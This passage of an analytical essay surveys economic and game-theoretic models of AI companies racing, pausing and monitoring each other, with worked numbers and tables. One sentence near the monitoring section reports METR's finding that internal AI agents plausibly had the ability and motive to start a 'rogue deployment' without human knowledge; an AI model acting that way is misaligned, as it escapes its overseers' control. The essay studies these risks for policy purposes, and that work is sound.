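The teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. With two teams, and e and μ both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. If μ is close to zero, they take almost no precautions.

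Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety Δ lower than the leader's, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is Δ/e or less. The leader can therefore afford to be careful only if it is well ahead. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

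| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity makes every case safer, and so does a greater role for skill. More teams usually raise the chance of disaster, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

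Surprisingly, the first row shows that two teams who would face no risk of disaster if they didn't know where they stood face a 42 percent risk once they do. In this model, total ignorance is never worse than the other two cases. The last row shows that public knowledge can be the safer of those two.

Much of this depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a logit contest between two states, in which a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they cut safety less if they are far apart and drastically more if they are close. The paper finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. It cites Einstein, who later wrote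 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

However, people don't always become more cautious when one is far ahead of the other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 participants race in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and a faster, riskier one. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often they chose the risky step. They chose it more often after their opponent had, and there was weaker evidence that they also chose it more often when they were behind. Only the person taking the risk could suffer from it, and the researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so the result is suggestive at best. But it is a reason to doubt that a company would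 accept a distant second place as calmly as companies do in the models.

A warning about AI's dangers can also reveal progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a company that can publish verified evidence that AI has a dangerous capability. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the company is ahead and speed up. The most advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. The rival speeds up only if it thinks it can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, the news would discourage it. Warnings still reduce the expected danger on balance when a company's only reward for issuing them is a lower risk of accident. To show how quickly companies react to news, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing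 rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### How much danger a company accepts to avoid a month's delay

Unlike these models, the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, puts a value on a one-month lead. It covers a takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research.

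The danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level by about 64 percent. Slowing down gives that knowledge time to build up, but it also means more months with dangerous systems in use. In the main example, the benefit from added safety knowledge is usually larger than the harm from longer exposure, so delay usually makes the companies safer.

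A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each of the N companies has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π in a logit contest. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π = Π/(Π + NB). With three companies and a prize of 3B, π is one half. The winner then has 4B and each of the others has B, which is some way from winner-take-all.

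Let V be the reduction in cumulative danger (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) when every company takes one month longer. Gan works out how large V has to be before a company will accept the delay:

1. **The benefit of waiting.** If one company delays alone, the danger falls by only V/N, because the other companies' systems are as dangerous as before.
2. **The cost of waiting.** The company receives everything a month later, which costs it r, its monthly discount rate. It also falls a month behind, which lowers its chance of winning by k(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of what the company expects to be worth, that loss is k(N − 1)π/N.
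3. **The hurdle.** The company accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)π.

For three companies, Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and k, which the paper writes as κ, at 0.075. A year's lead then multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Falling a month behind lowers a company's chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 2.5 percent. Discounting brings the total loss to 2.75 percent. Since a company that delays alone gets only a third of V, V must be three times that loss, or about 8.3 percent, to offset it.

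Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.50 from each company ignoring the danger that its speed creates for the other two, and 7.5 from the contest. A common rule that delayed all three together would not change any company's chance of winning, and the companies would accept any month of delay that reduced the danger by at least 0.25 percent.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
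|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, k = 0.075 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, k halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, k doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Racing, k = 0 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is close to a pause, since it leaves less than a thousandth of the companies' computing power for capability research. Halving k has a much larger effect than doubling it, because companies that are already racing hard soon run out of computing power to divert. Halving the prize's share π has almost the same effect as halving k, since the hurdle depends on their product.

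A promise alone would not keep companies to the common rule here. At that slow pace, another month of delay reduces the danger by only 0.25 percent, and each company requires a reduction of 8.3 percent. But each company in the model chooses one research share and can't change it later, so none can respond to a breach. The 8.3 percent hurdle therefore measures the temptation to break a pause without accounting for any threat of retaliation.

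### What the fitted numbers can support

Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research and finds that a month's delay is worth 8.3 percent at that pace. Rather than measuring k, Gan then sets it so that the hurdle equals that figure. Since discounting and the shared danger supply only 0.75, the contest has to supply the rest. The result is therefore not evidence that companies race or that the contest makes them race. A smaller prize in a more decisive contest would have fitted equally well.

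The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule. If each company instead first takes full account of the danger its own research adds for everyone, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Neither figure is right by itself, because the two forces multiply each other. The average of the two figures is 65 percent.

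The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69 percent if it goes first and 20 percent if it goes second. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the companies would put more than half their computing power into capability research even with no contest, because waiting would reduce the danger too little to be worth even the 0.75.

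The survey medians of 5 to 10 percent fall in that range, although they aren't forecasts for a race at full speed. If we accept them unadjusted, making AI less winner-take-all would not be enough to stop the companies from racing.

### When coming second is worth nothing

In Gan's model a greater danger still makes companies slow down. In the model by Tan, where the shared loss cancels out, the choice between leading and following depends instead on the follower's share of the prize, S. Let I be the leader's investment and a the chance that the AI is safe. A player deploys to avoid coming second once the AI is worth more than

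I/((1 − 2S)a)

The size of the disaster, D, affects only the value at which deploying is profitable in expectation, which is (I + (1 − a)D)/((1 − S)a). The suicide region lies between the two values. In the earlier example, I was 1, a was one half and D was 20. Varying the follower's share gives:

| Follower's share of the prize | Deploys to avoid coming second above | Deploying is profitable above |
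|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 22 |
| 25% | 4 | 29 |
| 40% | 10 | 37 |
| 47.6% | 42 | 42 |

The region closes only when the follower gets almost half the prize, but a smaller share can be enough in a particular case. If the prize is worth 10 and the follower gets 40 percent, both roles have an expected value of −8, so neither player gains by going first.

Tan assumes that S is close to zero because the first country with AGI would dominate the others militarily and economically, so even a serious accident would not end the race. The accident would make the players think D was larger, but D doesn't affect when they deploy. If each also trusted its own safety work more than its rival's, the accident would make them hurry. Tan therefore expects voluntary pause agreements to fail unless something changes the payoffs, such as a fund that shares the winner's gains.

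Tan's argument goes too far as a general claim about pauses, because the model leaves out the possibility that both companies wait. An accident that frightened both companies might convince each that the other was ready to stop. The argument is strongest late in a race, when a company believes that its rival is about to finish and that second place is worth nothing.

### How long leads have lasted

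So far, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of AI models into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Using the same data, The Decoder reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model had led for about seven weeks.

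With k at 0.075, a seven-week lead would give a company a 53 percent chance of beating one otherwise equal rival. k would have to be about 1.4, or 18 times as high, for the same lead to give it a 90 percent chance. Someone who thinks AI is winner-take-all must believe either that future leads will last much longer, or that something will soon allow a lead of a few weeks to decide who wins.

The index may make leadership look less secure than it is. It ranks models, so when a company replaces its own best model, one lead ends and another begins even though the company stays in first place. Differences at the top are also small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, scores 161.0, with margins of error that overlap almost entirely. Companies may also have better models than the ones they release. In April 2026, as Ding recounts, Anthropic disclosed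 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag behind the best closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. SemiAnalysis instead measured how long open models take to match the first closed model of each new generation, and found that this time halves with each generation. Test scores may make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. Interconnects notes that open-weight models do unexpectedly well on many benchmarks but are less robust in use, for example with long documents. A lag of a few months rules out a lasting monopoly on any given capability, but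 the leader could still earn most of the money in the meantime.

Customers don't seem very loyal either. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), several business leaders said their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch. The investor Tunguz (2026) put the share of customers who stay with an AI model after five months at between high single digits and about 40 percent, against roughly 90 percent for ordinary software. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the figures come from Tunguz's blog, where he calls the software figure an aggressive assumption.

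Easy switching between AI models makes a pause less stable if rivals respond slowly to cheating and more stable if they respond fast. A company that broke the pause with a better model could win customers within weeks, which makes cheating more tempting at first. But it would lose them just as fast once its rivals caught up, so it could not count on a few months of cheating to bring in years of extra revenue.

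### Whether automated research would make a lead permanent

The argument that the winner would take all is more about the future of AI than its past. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI may be a race with no finish line, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. Followers can also benefit from the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. But Askell and colleagues add that if progress became extremely fast, the gaps between companies would probably grow, and the leader might use its advantage to undermine the others.

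AI that does AI research could bring this about. Gan's model shows how, although that isn't its purpose. At full speed, the takeoff reaches the halfway point of the model's capability scale after about 15 months and the top three months later. By the model's formulas, a follower that is always three months behind trails by about 4 percent of the scale when the leader is three months into the takeoff. It trails by half of the scale when the leader reaches the top, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

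That still doesn't make the lead permanent. The follower reaches the same point three months later, unless the leader has used the time to lock in its position. The leader might sign customers to multi-year contracts, buy up the supply of chips, or do something more hostile. Aschenbrenner's warning that months behind could mean behind for good holds only if the leader does something like this, because fast progress alone doesn't make a lead permanent. The record of short leads can't refute the warning, because it comes from a period when AI was not yet doing most of the research.

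A company deciding whether to break a pause has to guess which of these situations it is in. If it expects its rivals to catch up within weeks, as they have since 2024, a secret head start is worth little. If it believes the next few months will produce an AI that can take over its research, it may think the same head start is worth the whole prize, even if a different company still takes the lead every seven weeks.

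## How the threat of renewed racing holds a pause together

In Gan's model, companies fix their speed at the start, so rivals can't respond if one of them breaks a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each of two companies can see what the other is doing and speed up or slow down at any moment. A company that breaks a pause therefore starts a race without gaining a head start, because its rival can respond immediately.

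### A safety threshold that moves

Speeds run from 0 to 1, and the safety threshold advances at speed g. Danger begins only when the leading company's capability passes the threshold. Disaster then arrives at a hazard rate that either stays constant or rises with the distance past the threshold. Stopping ended the danger at once in *Racing to Ruin*, but here systems beyond the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up with them.

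Racing raises a company's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, each company's profit still grows when both race, but only at rate α − β.

Companies that cooperate race up to the threshold, because doing so is not dangerous, and then pace. If they are already a little past it, they pause until safety catches up. A pause is temporary in this model because both companies would rather develop than stand still once the danger has gone.

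### When racing pays and when it doesn't

Suppose two companies are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, with α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard λ beyond the threshold. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if it is a decade, a company's own racing raises its profit by 20 percent a year, its rival's racing lowers it by 10 percent a year, and both companies discount at 30 percent a year.

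A profit that grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) times its initial level. If both companies pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β), or 0.5, and they face no danger. If both race forever, their profits grow at α − β, or 1, but the hazard acts like extra impatience:

- Both pace: 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4
- Both race: 1/(3 − 1 + λ) = 1/(2 + λ)

Racing together is worth more than pacing together if λ is below 0.5. In general, this boundary is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that both companies get from going at full speed. Permanent pacing can't last below the boundary, because a company that races forever gets more than it would from pacing. It gets at least the value of a joint race, since its rival can't go any faster than full speed.

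Racing at all times stops being an equilibrium when λ exceeds a higher boundary, **(1 − g)α**, which is 1 here. Suppose a company is ahead and exactly at the threshold, and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to speed g for a moment, it gives up growth at rate (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard for that moment. Slowing down is worthwhile if λ is above 1. A company that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger this way, because the rival would still push the frontier forward.

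Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. On the decade reading, those are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. To see what the threat adds, compare these values with the payoffs of companies that choose a speed at the start and can never change it:

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Race while rival paces | Both race | Pace while rival races | Game if speeds are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
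| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.370 | 0.270 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

At 0.3, both companies prefer the race, so no threat of racing could deter them. At 1.2, a company would rather pace as long as its rival does, even if the rival would never retaliate. The threat matters at 0.7, where a company that raced against a passive rival would raise its payoff from 0.400 to 0.455, but if the rival retaliates at once, the payoff falls to 0.370.

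### Why a breach doesn't pay

Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this. When mutual racing is a credible threat, two companies that are level at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if, at every point along the way, each values it at least as highly as a permanent race. The result holds for any profit formula in which a company's own progress always raises its profit at a proportional rate of at least α and its rival's progress never raises that profit, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α.

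A grim trigger strategy holds the pause together by making any departure from pacing start a permanent race. The rival responds at once, so the company that departed never gets the 0.455. No arrangement can hold a company to less than the value of a race, because the company can always get that much by racing.

The threat is credible because neither company would want to hold back once the race had begun. If a company let its capability fall a small amount d below the full-speed level, its profit would be lower from then on by a proportion of at least αd, while accumulated hazard would fall by at most λd/(1 − g). At a hazard of 0.7, the loss of profit is at least 2d and the reduction in hazard is at most 1.4d, so the company races.

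Patience matters less when rivals respond immediately to a broken pause, because the developer that broke it gains nothing before they resume racing. In a game played in rounds, a cheat always keeps one round's gain, which later losses must outweigh. A delay in detecting the breach would restore some of that gain.

The punishment can also be temporary. Fudenberg and Koh describe an arrangement in which a company that falls behind races until it catches up, after which both companies pause or pace again. If one company sprints, its rival matches each advance, so both end up past the threshold and neither has a lead. With the profit formula above, this works under the same condition as the grim trigger. It also seems more practical, since one mistake doesn't have to end the pause permanently.

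But there is a limit to how late a pause can begin. If the two companies are level and already past the threshold, the paper's formulas imply that, at a hazard of 0.7, they will pause only if safety can catch up within 0.07 units of time, or about eight months if one unit is a decade. If it would take longer, both prefer to race forever. At a hazard of 1.2, they would wait up to about 22 months.

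The same threat can also support cooperation that isn't safe. In the middle region, if α is larger than r + λ, the companies can both earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Each accepts the other's turn because it expects its own and because a departure would set off a permanent race. But taking turns carries a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

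### What favors pacing

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because a company that paces gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3, which had allowed only racing, is now in the middle region, and a hazard of 0.7 is above it. Faster safety research can also make a race less dangerous, because the frontier moves away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that this never outweighs the first effect under their assumptions about the hazard. But if the danger starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, a racing equilibrium can still exist even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

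A higher hazard makes racing worth less and leaves the value of pacing unchanged. Patience helps sustain the pause only if the hazard grows during the race, because a patient company gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate r doesn't affect whether racing or pacing is worth more.

For a rising hazard, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value. It is 0.9 in the first section's example, where the leader lost slightly by slowing down alone. If r is 1.5 instead of 3, the effective hazard rises to 1.26, which is above the upper boundary. If r is 10, it falls to 0.33, and permanent pacing becomes impossible.

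Stronger rivalry can also favor pacing. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3. When a rival matches every move, neither company gains ground, and the more each one's progress hurts the other, the less they get out of racing together. In Gan's model, by contrast, competition for the prize drives the race because companies can gain on a rival that doesn't respond.

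When the hazard rises with distance past the threshold, a company that intends to cooperate may still race for a while first. Suppose it has a lead and is only slightly past the threshold, so the danger is still small. If it stopped now, its rival would close the gap at full speed. The leader may therefore do best to keep its lead a little longer and pause once the danger has grown. Its rival then catches up, both wait for safety, and both pace. So a burst of development just before a pause isn't proof of bad faith. If the hazard is constant, the leader has no reason to delay, and it either slows down at once or races forever.

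### Getting out of a race

At a hazard of 0.7, both companies would gain about 8 percent if they moved together from permanent racing to permanent pacing. But neither company can gain by slowing down if it is certain that the other will race.

Companies that are level in the race don't need to be very confident that their rival will pace before they try it themselves. Suppose that, on the decade reading, one company paces for a month and returns to racing if its rival hasn't followed. It loses about 0.8 percent of the value of racing if the trial fails and gains 8 percent if it succeeds. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the company thinks there is at least a 9 percent chance that its rival is ready to pace.

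Pacing is a bigger gamble for a company with a lead. Suppose it is half a year ahead. If it paces, its rival needs a year to catch up, and until then the rival behaves the same whether it intends to pace or to keep racing. The leader gets 0.383 if the rival then paces and 0.361 if it doesn't, compared with 0.370 for racing from the start. The leader should pace only if it sees at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will do the same after catching up.

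Public commitments could raise each company's confidence that its rival will pace. A promise to pause was worthless in the one-round prisoner's dilemma because each company wanted to break it. In the middle region, a company wants to pace if it expects its rival to, so it would keep its promise for as long as its rival paced. But a company that planned to race would also like its rival to slow down, and might make the same promise. Slowing down first is more convincing than a promise because the company loses ground by doing it.

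Whether a rival joins a pause depends on the hazard. When one company pauses, its rival is alone at the frontier, and only the rival's own progress creates new danger. At a hazard of 1.2, the rival would rather slow down than take that risk, so its concern for its own survival also protects the company that paused. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to bound the probability of disaster in any equilibrium, provided that safety advances at more than half of full speed and r is larger than α. At a hazard of 0.7, the rival would keep going unless it expected that to end the other company's cooperation.

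Suspicion can rule out a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, and that suspect the rival may be a type that never stops. If they have little trust that the rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two rational companies race forever falls quickly as trust rises further. Evidence that a rival is willing to stop could therefore end a race without changing anyone's profits.

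### If one company can win for good

Some critics argue that a pause is impossible because the threat of renewed racing works only if rivals can still carry it out. In their view, the first company to reach a certain level of AI could improve so quickly that nobody would ever catch up, and its rivals could do nothing to punish it. Each company would know this in advance and race to reach that level first. Since they would all expect the pause to fail at that point, they would have no reason to keep to it earlier either.

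The usual theorems about repeated games don't cover contests that can end for good. Heijnen and Dam (2018), in *Catastrophe and Cooperation*, study countries that pay to reduce the risk of a permanent climate catastrophe. In their model, patience doesn't guarantee cooperation, because very patient countries care mostly about the world after the catastrophe, when no country can punish another. Greater patience can even reduce their efforts. Yet the threat of ending cooperation often sustains as much total effort as the countries would have chosen together, although they don't divide that effort in the most efficient way.

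Cooperation is still possible when the game can end permanently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, disaster also ends the game, and this helps the pause because it gives both companies a reason to avoid racing. The prospect of victory would instead give a company that expected to win a reason to race.

A simple extension of the model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that while both companies race, one of them wins for good at a rate v, with even odds. The winner gets K times the value of permanent pacing and the loser gets nothing. Both companies still prefer pacing to racing if

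v(K/2 − 1) ≤ λ − (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is what the chance of victory adds to the race. The right side is how far the hazard exceeds the lower boundary. On the decade reading, with the earlier numbers, pacing remains preferable up to these chances of a final victory:

| Value of victory, as a multiple of pacing | Hazard of 7% a year | Hazard of 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | Any | Any |
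| 3 | 4% a year | 14% a year |
| 5 | 1.3% a year | 4.7% a year |
| 10 | 0.5% a year | 1.8% a year |

The central result is still that a company keeps to pacing only if it prefers pacing to a permanent race, and the value of the race now includes the chance of winning. Greater danger still helps sustain the pause, and two companies can still be stuck in a race that both dislike. But greater patience no longer reliably favors pacing, and the pause weakens as the finish approaches. Once victory is imminent, a company with a 50 percent chance of winning does better to race if the prize, discounted for the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster, is worth more than twice as much as pacing. If the prize before that discount is worth ten times as much as pacing, the pause holds only if the winner's AI has at most a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

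Roussel and colleagues likewise found that a moratorium could be stable even if the winner took everything, as long as losing control was harmful enough. The objection therefore does not rule out every pause. It is much stronger if a company could win before its rivals noticed that it had resumed, because the even odds in the table depend on rivals responding immediately.

Whether anyone can win permanently is uncertain. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue is a shared problem. But companies act on what their leaders believe. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI and sincerely believe the world would be best off if their own company won.

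That distrust could work in favor of a pause. If a leader thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as his own would be good, the expected prize from an even race is zero. But a leader who thinks his company should win may also think it will. Suppose each of two leaders puts his own chance of winning at 80 percent, values victory five times as much as pacing, and counts a rival's victory as an equally large loss. Each then expects a prize worth three times as much as pacing. They can't both be right about the odds, but both would race if they thought victory was close enough.

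### If safety research depends on new models

Fixing the safety speed generously assumes that safety research continues at the same rate however slowly the companies develop AI. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment research is nearly inseparable from capability research and may not flourish while capability research is on hold. It cites the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly did theoretical work, philosophy and toy experiments.

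If slower development reduced g from 0.5 to 0.2, the lower boundary would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the companies would prefer racing at a hazard of 0.7. If safety research stopped entirely, the companies could avoid the danger only by standing still, and they would prefer that to racing only at a hazard of 1 or more, twice what pacing required. A full stop is therefore harder to sustain than pacing unless safety research continues during the stop.

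The period before GPT-3 is a weak guide to a pause now, though. Researchers would still have today's models, which are far more capable than anything they had in 2020, and companies could move people and computing power from capability research to safety. That might raise g instead of lowering it. Whether g rises or falls probably depends on how long the pause lasts and on whether the important dangers appear only in models that nobody has built yet.

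### Unequal companies

Most of the paper gives the two companies the same profit formula, but the grim-trigger result also covers companies that differ. The pause holds only if both prefer pacing, so it depends on the company with more to gain from racing. Suppose a rival's progress lowers one company's profit at rate 1, as before, but lowers the other's at only 0.5, perhaps because it has more loyal customers. The second company's lower boundary is then 0.75. At a hazard of 0.7, which is below that boundary, it gets 0.455 from a permanent race and 0.444 from pacing, so it races and the first company has to follow.

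A large lead can have the same effect between companies that are otherwise identical. In the middle region, a leader at the threshold has to give up its lead before both companies can pace together. With the earlier numbers and a rival that will pace once it has caught up, these are the largest leads that a company would give up:

| Hazard λ | Largest lead, on the decade reading | How much more the leader earns than its rival |
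|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 months | 14% |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 34% |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 67% |
| 0.9 | 35 months | 141% |

Above a hazard of 1, the leader would wait no matter how far ahead it was. The exact number of months depends on the illustrative units, but the pattern suggests that close competitors can agree to pace their development at levels of danger where a dominant company would refuse.

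One solution would be to ask less of the reluctant company. In Heijnen and Dam's model, countries with little to fear from a catastrophe join an agreement only if they can do less than the others, and the most exposed countries make up the difference. AI companies would find this harder. Unlike a country that cuts its emissions by less, a company that develops a little faster than its rivals gains a lead over them that grows every month. The danger also depends on the most advanced company, so slower rivals can't offset that danger by being more careful.

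## Monitoring: what rivals can see, and how soon

The threat of renewed racing deters a company from breaking the pause only if its rivals would find out. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders often learn what a model can do only when it comes out. A company could therefore leave its public models unchanged, claim to have paused, and keep developing new ones in private. Fudenberg and Koh add this gap between private and public models to the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and work out how large a head start can get before the pause breaks down.

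### How long a breach can stay hidden

In this version, every new internal model stays hidden for a fixed time L, the detection lag, and then becomes public. Only public models earn money or create danger. Suppose two companies are pacing at speed g and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival notices only after time L, when the cheat has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then starts racing too, but neither can go faster than the other, so the cheat keeps that lead for as long as the race lasts.

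Take the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.7. Pacing is worth 0.400. Racing is worth 0.455 against a rival that never reacts and 0.370 against one that reacts at once. With a lag of L, its value lies in between:

0.455 − 0.084e^(−2.2L)

On the decade reading, where one unit of time is ten years, a one-year lag makes cheating worth 0.387, so the pause holds. A three-year lag makes it worth 0.411, so the pause fails. The two options are equal at a lag of about 0.20 time units, or two years. At a hazard of 0.9 the limit is about 0.61 units, or six years. For any constant hazard λ between 0.5 and 1, these numbers give a longest tolerable lag of

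L = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ)

| Hazard, on the decade reading | Longest tolerable lag | Cheat's lead when its rival reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 6% a year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 7% a year | 24 months | 12 months |
| 8% a year | 42 months | 21 months |
| 9% a year | 73 months | 37 months |

Below the lower boundary of 5 percent a year, monitoring doesn't help, because both companies prefer a race even if each sees everything the other does. At 10 percent or more, pacing needs no monitoring, because a company that cheated would lose by racing even if its rival never found out. Mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every detection lag, so better monitoring can protect a pause but isn't enough to start one.

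The lag in detection doesn't make the threat of retaliation less credible. When the rival sees the breach, it can't tell how far the cheater has advanced since, but Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle region the rival's best response is to race, however much progress the cheater is hiding.

The model probably understates the risk from hidden work, because it assumes that an unreleased AI model sits idle. A company can use such a model to speed up its own research. If this doubled the cheat's speed, its lead after a lag of L would be L(2 − g), which is three times the model's figure when g is 0.5. Hidden models may also be dangerous before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, studied the agents four companies were using internally in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",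 in which they would run without human knowledge.

### When a company can't see that its rival has stopped

Slow news can also keep a race going when both firms would like to end it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues.

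In their example, r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the hazard λ is 1. One unit of time is therefore the average wait for a disaster while the race continues. Measured against a firm's current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone without ever being noticed is worth 0.74. Stopping first is worth

0.74 + 9.26ω/(ω + 1.35)

This beats racing forever when the news rate is above

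rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

If news travels more slowly than the critical rate, endless racing is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by stopping first, though equilibria in which both firms stop also exist. Above the critical rate, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. The critical rate rises with impatience and with the profit from further progress. It falls with the danger and with the harm each firm's progress does to the other, since both make an endless race worse.

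A rate of 1/15 means the news takes 15 time units to arrive on average, while a disaster takes one. This rate is still enough because a random delay is sometimes short. The news arrives before the disaster about one time in 16, and a joint stop is worth so much more than a race that this chance suffices. If the news always took the same time to arrive, the longest tolerable lag would be about 2.3 units. The average lag is therefore a poor target for a monitoring system, because stability depends mostly on the chance of quick detection.

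Even with fast news, each firm would rather stop second, because it would then finish with the better technology. Both may therefore race past the ceiling, the point at which they would have stopped if they could see each other perfectly. But in this example, outlasting a rival adds only about 7.5/ω to a firm's profit, and each unit of time that both keep racing costs each firm about 7.5, so it makes little sense to hold out much longer than the average lag, 1/ω. The overshoot is roughly proportional to this lag, so halving the lag cuts the overshoot by about half.

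### Distrust and the temptation to wait and see

Suppose now that each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Let p be the chance that a rival is willing to stop, and ℓ = p/(1 − p) the odds. Two willing firms could end the race by stopping together on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Either way, if its rival is unwilling, a firm that stops gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 it would get by racing, so it risks losing 0.44.

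Stopping together also has to beat waiting for proof. A firm can let the agreed date pass, keep developing, and stop once it learns that its rival has stopped. Against a willing rival, that is worth

(r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ − α))

which comes to 4.4 at a news rate of 0.3 and 6.9 at a rate of 1. The firm keeps to the date only if ℓ times the shortfall from 10 is at least 0.44. It stops first only if ℓ times the gain from being followed is at least 0.44. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive because the rival follows sooner, but it also makes waiting cheaper, which undermines the joint stop.

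The table shows the effect when each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance (odds of 0.09) that its rival is willing to stop.

| News rate | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.3% | 26% | A joint stop and an endless race are both stable |
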